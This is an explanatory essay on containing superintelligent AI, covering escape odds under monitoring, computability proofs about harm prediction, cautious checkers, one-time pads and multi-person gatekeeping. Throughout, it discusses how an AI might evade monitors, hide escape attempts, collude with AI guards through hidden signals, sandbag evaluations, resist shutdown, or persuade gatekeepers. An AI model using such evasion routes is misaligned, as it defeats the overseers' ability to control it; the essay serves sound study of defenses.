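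Guards can face more options than they can block even without a large capability gap. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other defending it. The defender may realize that there are countless ways to steal it, most of which look innocent until it is too late. He could have thought of any of them himself but cannot block them all, so the museum's weakness matters more here than the thief's intelligence.

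### Whether there is an exit to find

If people cannot imagine how a superintelligence would get out, they should think an exit less likely, though perhaps only slightly. People sometimes treat this inability as a reason to think that it will get out, but they would be just as unable to imagine an exit if there were none. Suppose guards think it equally likely that their box has an exit and that it does not, and that they would find an existing exit 60% of the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance that there is one falls from 50% to about 29%. If they would find an exit only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 47%, so they learn very little from a failed search.

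The track record of similar boxes is better evidence. Babcock and colleagues found serious flaws in every major sandboxing product they examined, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that complicated software very likely has another. That record gives much less reason to expect a hidden way out of a block of granite.

Guards would learn more from having capable attackers test their defenses than from imagining attacks themselves, but they still wouldn't learn everything. Carlsmith notes that if Bob tries as hard as he can to break out of a prison and fails, Fred may be about as clever as Bob and still think of something Bob missed. Testers would need superhuman abilities to test a box meant for a superintelligence.

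Finding some exits may also require predictions that no agent can make. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, base their case on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, for example, weather forecasts are less accurate than historical averages. If an initial error δ grows as δe^(λt) and the largest tolerable error is Δ, the forecast lasts for a time T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ). So if the error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behavior unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. How much chaos in the brain affects behavior is still partly an open question.

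Several readers replied that an agent can steer events without predicting them. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table. Human manipulators also do quite well without a complete model of anyone's brain. These replies are fair, but steering requires frequent corrections, and a box can limit them. One reader suggested that if a manipulator must keep intervening to maintain its influence, a nature retreat might be enough to clear the victim's mind. Another pointed out that an AI can be far more capable than people without being omniscient. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each at a hundred times human speed, still couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead. Limits on prediction therefore rule out some escape plans but don't close the capability gap.

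The argument fails for a box with no exit, as the granite cave seems to be. A defender could claim instead that a large enough gap defeats any box useful enough to be worth building. This is more plausible because a useful box has a channel by design, and people act on what comes through it. But usefulness comes in degrees. A box that lets out one "yes" or "no" a month gives the agent far less opportunity to influence people than one that lets out engineering drawings, so the defender has to argue separately for each kind of channel.

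### One success in many attempts

A box that almost always holds will probably fail if the agent can keep trying to escape. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the agent has about a 63% chance of escaping within 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 3,000. The chance of at least one escape is also about 63% if 1,000 separate boxes are each tried once.

This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the agent. Suppose instead that the guards notice each failed attempt with probability *d*, and that they shut the agent down permanently the first time they do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the agent's chance of ever escaping is *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*), even with no limit on attempts. The results below are for *p* = 0.1% and a limit of 1,000 attempts.

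| Chance of noticing each failed attempt | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 43% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

Guards who miss nine failed attempts out of ten still reduce the chance of escape from 63% to 1%. They lose this benefit if they keep restarting the same agent in the same box. The benefit also shrinks when many organizations run similar agents. If 500 organizations each had guards who noticed half of all failed attempts, the chance that at least one agent would escape would again be about 63%.

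The calculation also depends on what the 0.1% means. It could mean that each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Or it could mean that the guards are 99.9% sure the box has no exit, and that the agent would find any exit on its first attempt, in which case a thousand attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Most real boxes are probably somewhere in between, with some faults that appear at random and others that are either always there or never there. If the box has a weakness to find, an agent that learns from its failures would do better than the calculation suggests.

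A capable agent would also try to keep the guards from noticing its attempts. If it rejects a flawed plan before acting on it, the guards may have nothing to see. Carlsmith considers an AI that needs five bad actions to copy itself out, while its overseers check one action in a thousand. The chance that they check none of the five is 0.999^5, or 99.5%. If it needed a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of checking at least one, by the same arithmetic as in the prisoner example. But the check has to come in time, and an AI that could complete its escape overnight would be gone before a human reviewer arrived in the morning.

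The agent may need only one successful escape, but if that escape takes many steps, the guards may be able to stop it by detecting a single step in time. A larger capability gap makes detection harder, because a more capable agent can find shorter routes and make its steps look more innocent.

### Whether only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence

If people cannot foresee or recognize an agent's strategies, another AI might do it for them. Carlsmith discusses this in *What is it to solve the alignment problem* (2024), under the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent could keep another from being able to take over. If that is true, humans cannot contain such an agent alone. Superintelligent agents that keep one another in check could also take over together, so people would have to prevent them from cooperating.

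Carlsmith finds the hypothesis worryingly plausible but not obviously true. An AI that is not an agent, such as a specialized program that looks for security flaws, might do some of the guarding, and so might ordinary tools whose behavior people can verify. Some kinds of defense could be much easier than attack, and humans can do part of the work. Even an imperfect check would make a takeover attempt more likely to fail, and an AI that expects to fail is less likely to try.

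In his later essay, Carlsmith argues that robust containment of a superintelligence would probably require superhuman help, though not necessarily from another superintelligent agent. The best helpers would be AIs that people can trust not to work against them and that are somewhat less capable than the superintelligence. A large number of these AIs, with enough computing power to check everything, might make up for being individually less clever.

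Without such AIs, people would have to rely on AI guards that might conspire with the prisoner. People could plant fake harmful actions to see whether the guards report them, or reword the prisoner's messages to destroy any hidden signals. Carlsmith calls this "an extremely dicey game", because a superintelligence might surpass people at secret cooperation by as much as at everything else.

This is pessimistic about whether people could contain such an agent by themselves, but it weakens the general argument, because the gap that matters most may be between the agent and its best trustworthy guard. People might be able to keep that gap small even as the agent becomes far more capable than they are.

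### While the gap is small

A middle position between trusting containment and giving up on it is to rely on it early and then less over time. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs that could not take over given reasonable precautions but could still do valuable work, including research on how to give later AIs safe goals. If people could recognize every harmful strategy available to such an AI, the main difficulty would disappear. He thinks people should rely on containment only temporarily, and that they will probably need a mature science of shaping AI motivations by the time they build full superintelligences.

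This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence so far, but "small gap" is ambiguous because an AI's abilities are uneven. It might be roughly as capable as its guards overall and still be far better than they are at finding flaws in software, which could be the one skill it needs to get out.

MIRI accepts that slow progress would give containment a better chance, but it doubts that the gap will stay small for long. It points to the board game Go, in which AI took about a year to go from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best. Critics reply that Go is unusual. Chess programs took about three decades to get from ordinary club strength to beating the world champion. In an exchange about MIRI's argument, one researcher estimated that having three years with roughly human-level AIs before much stronger ones arrived would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

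The two sides also disagree about how much anyone could learn in those years. People who share MIRI's view compare the situation to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can gain experience while the dragon is young and harmless, but they will have to apply it without a rehearsal once the dragon can burn the city down. Their opponents answer that lessons often carry over from one situation to another. For example, a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too.

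Both views can be right about different parts of a containment system. A steel door, like the chain, is no weaker against a cleverer prisoner. But a reviewer's success at spotting one AI's tricks is weak evidence that they would spot those of a much cleverer AI, because greater capability makes the tricks harder to spot. Experience with a small capability gap is therefore most useful for assessing barriers that do not depend on judgment.

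MIRI concludes that people should not build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that they can do so safely, and it wants an international halt. This conclusion depends on the five-step argument and also on MIRI's views that developers are very unlikely to give a superintelligence the right goals and would not stop in time on their own. In 1993, Vinge raised a related worry about building rules into a superhuman mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the mind clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favor the more dangerous version. Competition could also favor unboxed agents over boxed ones, even if the boxes work.

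Anyone who follows the middle position needs to know when the gap has become too large for containment to work. Direct tests may not reveal this if the AI sandbags (deliberately underperforms). Carlsmith suggests also predicting what an AI should be able to do from its training data, its results on other tasks and how earlier systems improved with scale. A score far below the prediction would be a warning sign.

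## What computability proofs show about containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting problem, a limit on what any algorithm can work out about computer programs, to prove a theorem about predicting what a program will do. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that containment is hopeless, because a box can hold a program without predicting what it will do. Showing that would take an argument covering every possible box, which a mathematical proof could in principle provide.

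### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, and others, such as one that prints "hello" endlessly, run forever. The halting problem is to find a single algorithm (a step-by-step procedure) that can correctly determine, in a finite time, whether any program will finish on a given input. No such algorithm exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

Running the program and waiting is not enough. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to watching a kettle, since waiting can confirm that it boils but never that it won't. An algorithm might do better by reading the program's text, as a person can with the "hello" program, but a proof of only a few lines shows that this cannot always work. Christopher Strachey, to whom Turing had once explained a proof, later published a short version in a letter to a journal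 (Strachey, 1965).

Suppose the algorithm exists, and call it H. Now write a program P with two steps:

1. Ask H whether P will finish.
2. If H answers yes, loop forever. If H answers no, stop.

If H answers yes, P loops forever, so H was wrong. If H answers no, P stops, so H was wrong again. An algorithm that is always right therefore cannot exist. (P can ask about itself because a program is only text, and a program can include instructions for reproducing its own text.)

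A different algorithm could judge P correctly, although it would fail on some other program. For any given program, some algorithm gives the right answer. Even one that always answers "yes" is right about every program that finishes. Calling a question undecidable means only that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, and returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm, then blocks the program if the result is TRUE and lets it run if FALSE.

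To show that no algorithm can compute Harm in every case, they construct a program called HaltHarm. Its input is any other program T, together with an input I for T, and it also has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm people.

They assume that T runs in isolation, so the first step hurts nobody. HaltHarm reaches the second step if T finishes, and never reaches it if T runs forever. In symbols:

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

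Anyone with an algorithm for Harm could therefore find out whether T halts by checking whether HaltHarm would do harm when it runs T. That would solve the halting problem, so no algorithm for Harm can work for every program and input.

To apply this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could carry out any computation that any computer can, that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

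The proof does not depend on the agent's intelligence. HaltHarm is two lines long, and a schoolchild could write a program that defeats a given checker. A superintelligent computer checking the schoolchild's programs would face the same limit as people checking a superintelligence. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that containment gets harder as the capability gap grows.

The assumption about computation also fails to rule out containment, because it applies to human prisoners too. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine", one that can carry out any computation. A prisoner with a notepad meets that description and could harm people. A locked cell can still hold such prisoners, even though no algorithm can predict everything they might do.

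### Checking particular programs

People can often prove whether a particular program will finish, even though no algorithm can do so for every program. For example, the tool T2 can prove that certain parts of Windows device drivers always finish. To show how hard prediction is, Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 tiny programs, each with five internal states, that nobody had proved would run forever. An online group of amateurs and professionals settled the remaining five-state cases in 2024.

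Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but argue that, since nobody can check an arbitrary AI, developers should build AIs from parts they have already proved safe, using only operations that preserve the proof. They also want every AI to be guaranteed to finish. An ordinary neural network always finishes because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps for each answer.

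If an AI always finishes its computation, it is possible in principle to determine whether it is safe, but it may still be unsafe, and testing a network on every input of *L* bits would take 2^*L* tests. The guarantee of finishing is also easy to lose. In the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the same researchers warn that if a developer puts a language model that always finishes in a loop that feeds its output back to it, the resulting agent may never finish. Stopping the loop after a fixed number of rounds restores the guarantee but limits how long the agent can work.

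### A checker that is never wrong when it approves

A checker can avoid ever approving a dangerous program by rejecting every program it cannot verify as safe. That may be enough for containment, which doesn't require a correct verdict on every program.

Suppose programs run on a machine connected to a door, and OPEN is the only instruction that opens the door. A checker approves a program if the word OPEN appears nowhere in its text and rejects it otherwise. Two of the programs below search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The conjecture was still unresolved in November 2026, when Pérez-Acle used a program like the last one as an example.

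| Program | Does it ever open the door? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Print 2 + 2 | No | Approve |
| OPEN | Yes | Reject |
| If 1 = 2, OPEN | No | Reject |
| Search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture; if there is one, print it and stop | No | Approve |
| Search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture; if there is one, OPEN | Only if the conjecture is false | Reject |

The checker never wrongly approves a program, because a program without OPEN cannot open the door. It approves the fourth program even though nobody knows whether that program will ever finish, so it does not have to solve the halting problem. But it also rejects the third program, which is safe, and probably the fifth as well.

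A better checker could ignore instructions that follow an impossible condition, and would then approve the third program. But no improvement can remove every mistaken rejection. For example, a program Q could be written to open the door if the checker approves Q, and otherwise stop. A checker that never approves an unsafe program has to reject Q. Q then stops without opening the door, so the rejection was mistaken. Pérez-Acle proves more generally that any such checker fails to approve some safe program only slightly longer than the checker itself.

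Q uses the same trick as Strachey's program P, which shows that a perfect checker cannot exist. But Q only makes a cautious checker reject one program unnecessarily. No author, however clever, can use this trick to get a cautious checker to approve a dangerous program.

A cautious checker fails to clear some safe programs, and how many depends on the programs and the rule. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a simple language. Cautious methods cleared 98.2% of them as never performing a forbidden action, and were never wrong. When the rule was that a program's published output must not depend on a secret, the methods cleared only 42.6% of the programs whose correct answer was known. These programs are tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about an AI system, but the contrast suggests that guaranteeing against leaks may mean failing to clear more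 safe programs than guaranteeing against particular actions.

Cautious checkers are already in use. The core of the Linux operating system runs small add-on programs through eBPF only if a checker, the eBPF verifier, can prove them safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires a program's supplier to attach a safety proof that a simple checker can verify. Both methods guarantee only that the program follows the stated rule, and only if the checker and the machine it runs on work as designed.

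### Limits on memory and time

Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking the halting problem does not apply to them. A computer with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*m* states. If it gets no new input and is still running after 2^*m* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same cycle forever. But this is little practical help, because just 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, allow around 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

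A time limit is more useful. If a program may run for only an hour, guards can run it for an hour in a sandbox where OPEN does nothing and see whether it tries to open the door. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. If the checker finished in five minutes, the program would have 55 minutes left to make the prediction false, but if the checker took the whole hour, the program would run out of time before it could act.

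A trial run shows only how an AI behaves on the input the guards used. An AI that talks to people and reacts to events takes in much of the world as input, and nobody can copy that into a sandbox.

### Blocking instead of predicting

Guards can avoid having to predict what a program will do by letting it run and blocking the forbidden action whenever the program attempts it. The chain across the cave similarly stops anyone who tries to get past, so no one needs to forecast who will try. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) formally distinguishes between checking whether an instruction passes through a guarded boundary and determining what the code behind the boundary computes. Designers can build a system so that the check is decidable, even though no algorithm can determine in general what the code computes.

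Melo and colleagues propose something similar for an AI's answers. A judge program checks each answer as it comes out and replaces any it classifies as harmful with a harmless one. The judge never has to predict what the AI will say next, as long as the AI always finishes its answer. But it must recognize harmful answers, and the researchers admit that defining a judge that can do this is the main difficulty.

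The theorem is consistent with these examples because Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable only if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed box that lets nothing out doesn't meet this definition because it also stops harmless actions. The proof relies on a perfect box of this kind, since running T is harmless only if T cannot affect the outside world.

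Blocking works less well against leaks than against actions. If a program breaks a rule by opening a door, anyone watching can see it. But suppose the rule is that the program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it has read. Pérez-Acle shows that no method can confirm every violation of this rule, let alone every case of compliance. Two reports that match so far may differ on the next page, and a report that seems to have stopped short may only be slow. So guards worried about leaks may do better to limit how much the program can publish than to try to judge each message.

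### Whether a useful program could pass

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious checker is of little use if it rejects every program worth running. Engineers use formal proofs to verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling software. But a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need powerful sensors and a fully general programming language, and they think this rules out the available methods of verification.

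In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) develops the objection into a trade-off between safety and generality. He argues that no checker for a general AI can approve only what is safe, approve everything that is safe, and be fast enough to use. A cautious checker blocks some safe actions. For instance, if an AI had to attach a safety proof to each action, it could not take a safe action whose proof was too long.

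He also considers AIs that rewrite their own code. He proves that, for a broad class of ways programs might change, no algorithm can always tell whether a certificate for the current version will still hold after the next change. He concludes that a guarantee can last only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a program rewrites itself every night in a language that has no OPEN instruction, on a machine that runs only that language. It may compute something new every day, but people can be sure that no version will open the door. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the allowed changes can avoid his theorem, but considers this a loss of generality. For a rule as narrow as "never open the door", the loss can be small, because the program can still carry out any calculation.

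The objection that a useful superintelligence may well be a program nobody can show to be safe is much stronger when the rule is "never harm people". A real program has no HARM instruction to search for. A chemical formula or a piece of financial advice might be harmful or not depending on what people do with it, and a superintelligence would be useful largely because people acted on its answers. The main obstacle is that nobody can define harm precisely enough to check for it, which solving the halting problem would not change.

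### Wider claims that AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means, whether by confining it in a box or by choosing its goals carefully. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can completely verify a program as simple as tic-tac-toe, but thinks the best they can hope for with advanced AI is "Safer AI", which will never be 100% safe. He considers this inadequate when humanity's survival is at stake.

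Part of Yampolskiy's case is that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, but nobody has shown that controlling AI is possible. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes success for granted. However, the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't show that it is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between a mathematical proof of impossibility and "I can't see any way to do that".

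His standard of complete safety is also hard to defend as a guide to action. An argument that the chance of a catastrophic escape can never reach zero shows only that containment is never certain, and a box that cut that chance from 10% to 0.1% would still be much better than no box.

The philosopher Sawsan Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, gives five reasons why complete control is impossible. She defines complete control as being able to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Her constraints are:

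- Incompleteness: some orders contradict themselves. An AI cannot obey "Disobey this order" without disobeying it.
- Indeterminacy: people disagree about morality, and no set of rules may capture it fully.
- Incorrigibility: an AI may resist correction or shutdown if these would interfere with its goals.
- Unverifiability: a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own reliability, so an AI that acts only on proofs may be unable to prove that a more powerful successor is safe.
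- Incomputability: no algorithm can predict harm in every case, as Alfonseca and colleagues proved.

These problems differ in kind, and most of them concern giving an AI good goals or predicting it. An order that nobody can obey does not weaken the barriers around an AI. Incorrigibility matters most for containment because it gives the AI a reason to look for a way out, but it does not give the AI a means of escape. Containment also does not require full prediction, since a bowl with a lid holds a goldfish well enough even though nobody can fully predict what the fish will do.

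Haider still recommends imperfect containment, including monitoring an AI while it runs and keeping people involved in its decisions. She wants to spend resources on reducing risk instead of pursuing absolute control. Despite her paper's title, her practical advice is close to that of many people who work on containment.

### The title and the press release

*We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release for the 2021 paper, presents the result as showing that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". Further down, it correctly gives the much narrower result that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm. It also mentions walling an AI off from the internet and all other devices, and its only objection is that this would make the AI much less useful.

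In the release, co-author Iyad Rahwan says that, in practice, if a containment algorithm produces no output, people may not know whether it is still analyzing the threat or has stopped to contain the AI, which makes the algorithm unusable. But operators could set a deadline and keep the AI contained if they had no answer by then. Like any cautious check, this would sometimes delay a harmless AI.

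The paper's title overstates its result too. In the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues wrote that "such containment" was impossible in principle, but by 2021 they had changed this to "total containment". In the published version, they also explain that the limit applies to any single algorithm, and allow that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero. They suppose that people could contain a superintelligence perfectly while experts tested it, and ask whether the experts could then be certain that it was harmless, which is a question about when to release it. A more accurate title would have been "No Algorithm Can Predict Every Harmful Program", because the result applies equally to programs that nobody would call intelligent.

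## Barriers that do not depend on outthinking the prisoner

A steel chain is no weaker when the prisoner is cleverer. If people could contain an agent entirely with barriers like that, the capability gap would matter much less. In their 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for such barriers in computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They argue that even a superintelligence would have to work within these limits.

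Few people would dispute that such limits exist. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think AI progress might keep accelerating beyond the human level, but they are certain that this would not by itself make a superintelligence omnipotent. But an agent can fall far short of omnipotence and still be very hard to hold, because a limit helps a guard only if the agent would run into it before getting out. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep and can copy themselves.

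### Three kinds of limit

Computational complexity is about how much work a calculation takes. Multiplying the primes 53 and 61 to get 3,233 is easy. Recovering the two primes from 3,233 takes longer, and the difference grows enormously for larger numbers. The encryption system RSA relies on this difference, as Zhang explains in *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026). Alice publishes N, the product of two secret primes p and q, along with a number e, and anyone can use these numbers to encrypt a message to her. Someone who knows p and q can easily compute (p − 1)(q − 1), and from it the private number d that decrypts the message. With p = 53, q = 61 and e = 17, (p − 1)(q − 1) is 3,120 and d is 2,753, because dividing 17 × 2,753 by 3,120 leaves a remainder of 1. In practice N often has 617 digits.

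Information theory studies what data can reveal, however well someone analyzes it. If somebody flips a coin in a closed room and nothing that leaves the room depends on the result, nobody outside can work out how it landed.

As in the granite cave, physical manipulation is limited by the force, energy, materials and time it takes to move matter. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which summarizes some of the longer work by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, therefore recommends "dumb" precautions over sophisticated ones. An AI might conceivably hack a very advanced lock by blinking a light at it, but it "couldn't kick down a wall without limbs". The developers could keep the AI in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), deny it anything with moving parts and bury everything in a concrete bunker.

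Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to use these limits as primitives, the basic building blocks of a secure system, like ciphers. Engineers combine primitives into protocols, such as the rules by which two people exchange keys, and add practices that keep the protocol usable for staff, who might otherwise write down the key where others can see it. They also need a threat model, which sets out what the attacker can do. A threat model is useful in arguments about a superintelligence because people who expect an escape have to specify which ability the agent would use.

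### Alice, Bob and AIvan

To show how this might work, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine Alice sending Bob a message that an AI adversary called AIvan wants to read. They gradually increase AIvan's assumed abilities, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders respond by adding controls:

1. Alice and Bob move their keys offline, where AIvan cannot find them by searching a computer.
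2. They add Faraday shielding, so that their equipment does not give the secret away by radio.
3. They switch to post-quantum encryption, which relies on problems that experts believe to be hard even for quantum computers. (A large enough quantum computer could factor RSA's numbers quickly.)
4. They use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message.

Only the last of these makes the message unreadable without relying on some calculation being hard. Ordinary encryption protects against guessing the key. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a machine that made a billion billion guesses a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. But AIvan might find a shortcut, and nobody has proved that none exists for the ciphers in everyday use.

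General results about complexity do not fill this gap, because a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find, and a theorem about the worst case cannot guarantee that. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that if a problem is NP-hard, even a superintelligence has no efficient method that solves every instance of it (provided that P ≠ NP, an unproved conjecture). Many of the instances that matter may still be easy. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from complexity tend to ignore the extra resources an AI could bring to a problem and the large returns that a small advantage can produce. Both essays are about whether complexity would keep AI weak in general, not whether it can protect a message.

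This concern is no longer only theoretical. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported on December 5 that AI labs had confirmed flaws in important encryption. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the two companies found the flaws separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, they said that the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and that the federal post-quantum standards are unaffected, but they did not name an algorithm. Both companies plan to switch to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

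In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) cautions that weakening a mathematical assumption is not the same as breaking a cipher that relies on it. The same distinction applies to earlier findings. Zhang describes AI-assisted improvements to attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a simplified version of the standard cipher AES, neither of which compromised a system in use. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic puzzles.

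Barriers based on complexity are therefore less like the chain than they first appear, because a prisoner who is a good enough mathematician might be able to break a cipher just by thinking about it, which would not work on steel. The guards also cannot tell from the outside how close the prisoner is to breaking the cipher.

### A code that no intelligence can break

The one-time pad does not have this weakness. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the word DIG, and they already share the random key QHU. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z.

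| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | D (3) | I (8) | G (6) |
| Key | Q (16) | H (7) | U (20) |
| Sum, which Alice sends | T (19) | P (15) | A (26, which becomes 0) |

Bob subtracts QHU from TPA and gets DIG. AIvan sees only TPA. It can try all 26³ = 17,576 possible keys, but this gives it every three-letter string exactly once. The key CVN would turn TPA into RUN, and BHH would turn it into SIT. Alice picked her key at random, so she was as likely to pick either of these as QHU, and AIvan cannot tell which key she used.

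More precisely, whatever the message *m* is, the chance that Alice ends up sending TPA is 1/17,576. Seeing TPA therefore favors no message over any other, and by Bayes' theorem

P(*m* | TPA) = P(*m*).

If, before reading the letter, AIvan thought there was a 70% chance that the message was DIG, it should still think so afterward. Even a superintelligence would learn nothing about the message from the letter, and more computing power or new mathematics would not help.

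The proof requires the key to be truly random, secret, at least as long as the message, and never reused. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same key, AIvan can subtract one encrypted message from the other. This cancels out the key and leaves the difference between the original messages, which is often enough to work out both.

The pad also hides only the message's content. AIvan still knows that Alice sent three letters, and if it can guess the message, it can change what Bob reads. For example, if AIvan guesses DIG and replaces TPA with HBH, Bob will decrypt the message as RUN. Alice and Bob can protect themselves by using more shared random numbers to compute a tag for each message, which AIvan could forge only by extraordinary luck.

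Real equipment can break the proof's assumptions without anyone noticing. The forum post *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes the 131-B2, a machine that the US military used for one-time pads in the Second World War. In 1943, a Bell Labs researcher noticed by chance that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked whenever the machine combined a message with its key. The spikes revealed the message. Engineers could not eliminate the leak, and users eventually had to control the area within about 30 meters of the machine. More recently, security researchers recovered a 378-bit key from a phone by filming the power light on speakers connected to the same USB hub.

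The post proposes running an entire superintelligence in encrypted form. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so anything the AI produced would be meaningless to people without the key. Most such schemes rely on complexity, but the post proposes one based on a quantum version of the one-time pad. It would need a quantum computer, and programs would run at most three times slower. The post's author wants a computer to check the proof of secrecy, but still guesses that a superintelligence would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved the design. The 131-B2 suggests that such a flaw could be in the physical machine running the AI, because the proof covers only a mathematical description of that machine.

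AIvan wants to learn a secret, whereas an agent in a box may want to send a message of its own. A one-time pad can protect information the agent would need, such as the code to the door, but it cannot stop the agent from talking to its guards.

### Several people who must agree

Somebody has to know the code, and the agent can try to get it from that person. Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels", a security term for routes that bypass a protocol without breaking it. They hypothesize that an AI could not be sure of persuading anyone and would risk exposing itself by trying. They also suggest requiring several people to authorize an action, or dividing a secret among them.

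A one-time pad is a simple way to divide the code. If the code is DIG, one gatekeeper gets QHU and another gets TPA. Neither learns anything about the code alone, but together they can recover it by subtracting QHU from TPA, letter by letter. To divide the code among five people, the guards can give out four random strings and a fifth that makes all five add up to DIG.

Suppose that each of these five gatekeepers has a 10% chance of giving way, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But the same argument might work on all of them, especially if they have similar training and see the same messages. If there is a 5% chance that the agent finds one argument that sways everyone, and otherwise each still has an independent 10% chance of giving way, the total is

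0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 = 5.001%.

This is about 5,000 times higher. Adding another five gatekeepers would make almost no difference, since the total can never fall below 5%.

| Who has to give way for the door to open | If gatekeepers are independent | With a 5% chance that one argument sways all |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 44% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.001% |

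The gatekeeper percentages in the table are invented, but they show that the rule for opening the door can matter more than the number of gatekeepers. Five gatekeepers who can each open it alone are much worse than one. For switching the agent off, though, it makes sense to let any one of them act alone. If each of the five has an independent 50% chance of noticing trouble, there is a 97% chance that at least one will notice and shut the agent down.

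To bring down the 5%, the guards would have to make the gatekeepers less alike. Some gatekeepers could hold a share of the code without reading the agent's messages, so that the agent could reach them only through someone else. The guards could also make them wait a week before opening the door, so that they have time to check whether the emergency the agent described is real. These changes would make a shared failure less likely, but no one knows how to estimate the remaining risk from an agent more persuasive than any human.

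### People and equipment fail first

Critics of the RAND proposal doubt that an attacker would need to break the mathematics. The Stuxnet malware, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, crossed an air gap, probably on a USB drive. A Faraday cage does not help if somebody inside agrees to carry a message out, and encryption fails if somebody hands over the key. Limiting how much data can leave may not help if the agent needs to send very little. Ordinary human attackers have already beaten safeguards like these, so the critics think it is clearly wrong to expect such safeguards to hold against a superintelligence by default.

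A real box would probably break at its weakest point. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a code and a 1% chance of persuading a technician to reveal it. Its overall chance of getting through is about 1%, and a stronger code would barely reduce it. But a strong barrier is useful because it leaves the guards with fewer routes to watch. With no network connection, an agent needs a person, a portable drive or some physical leak to get a message out, and guards can search people and ban drives. Inspecting everything that passes through an internet connection would be much harder.

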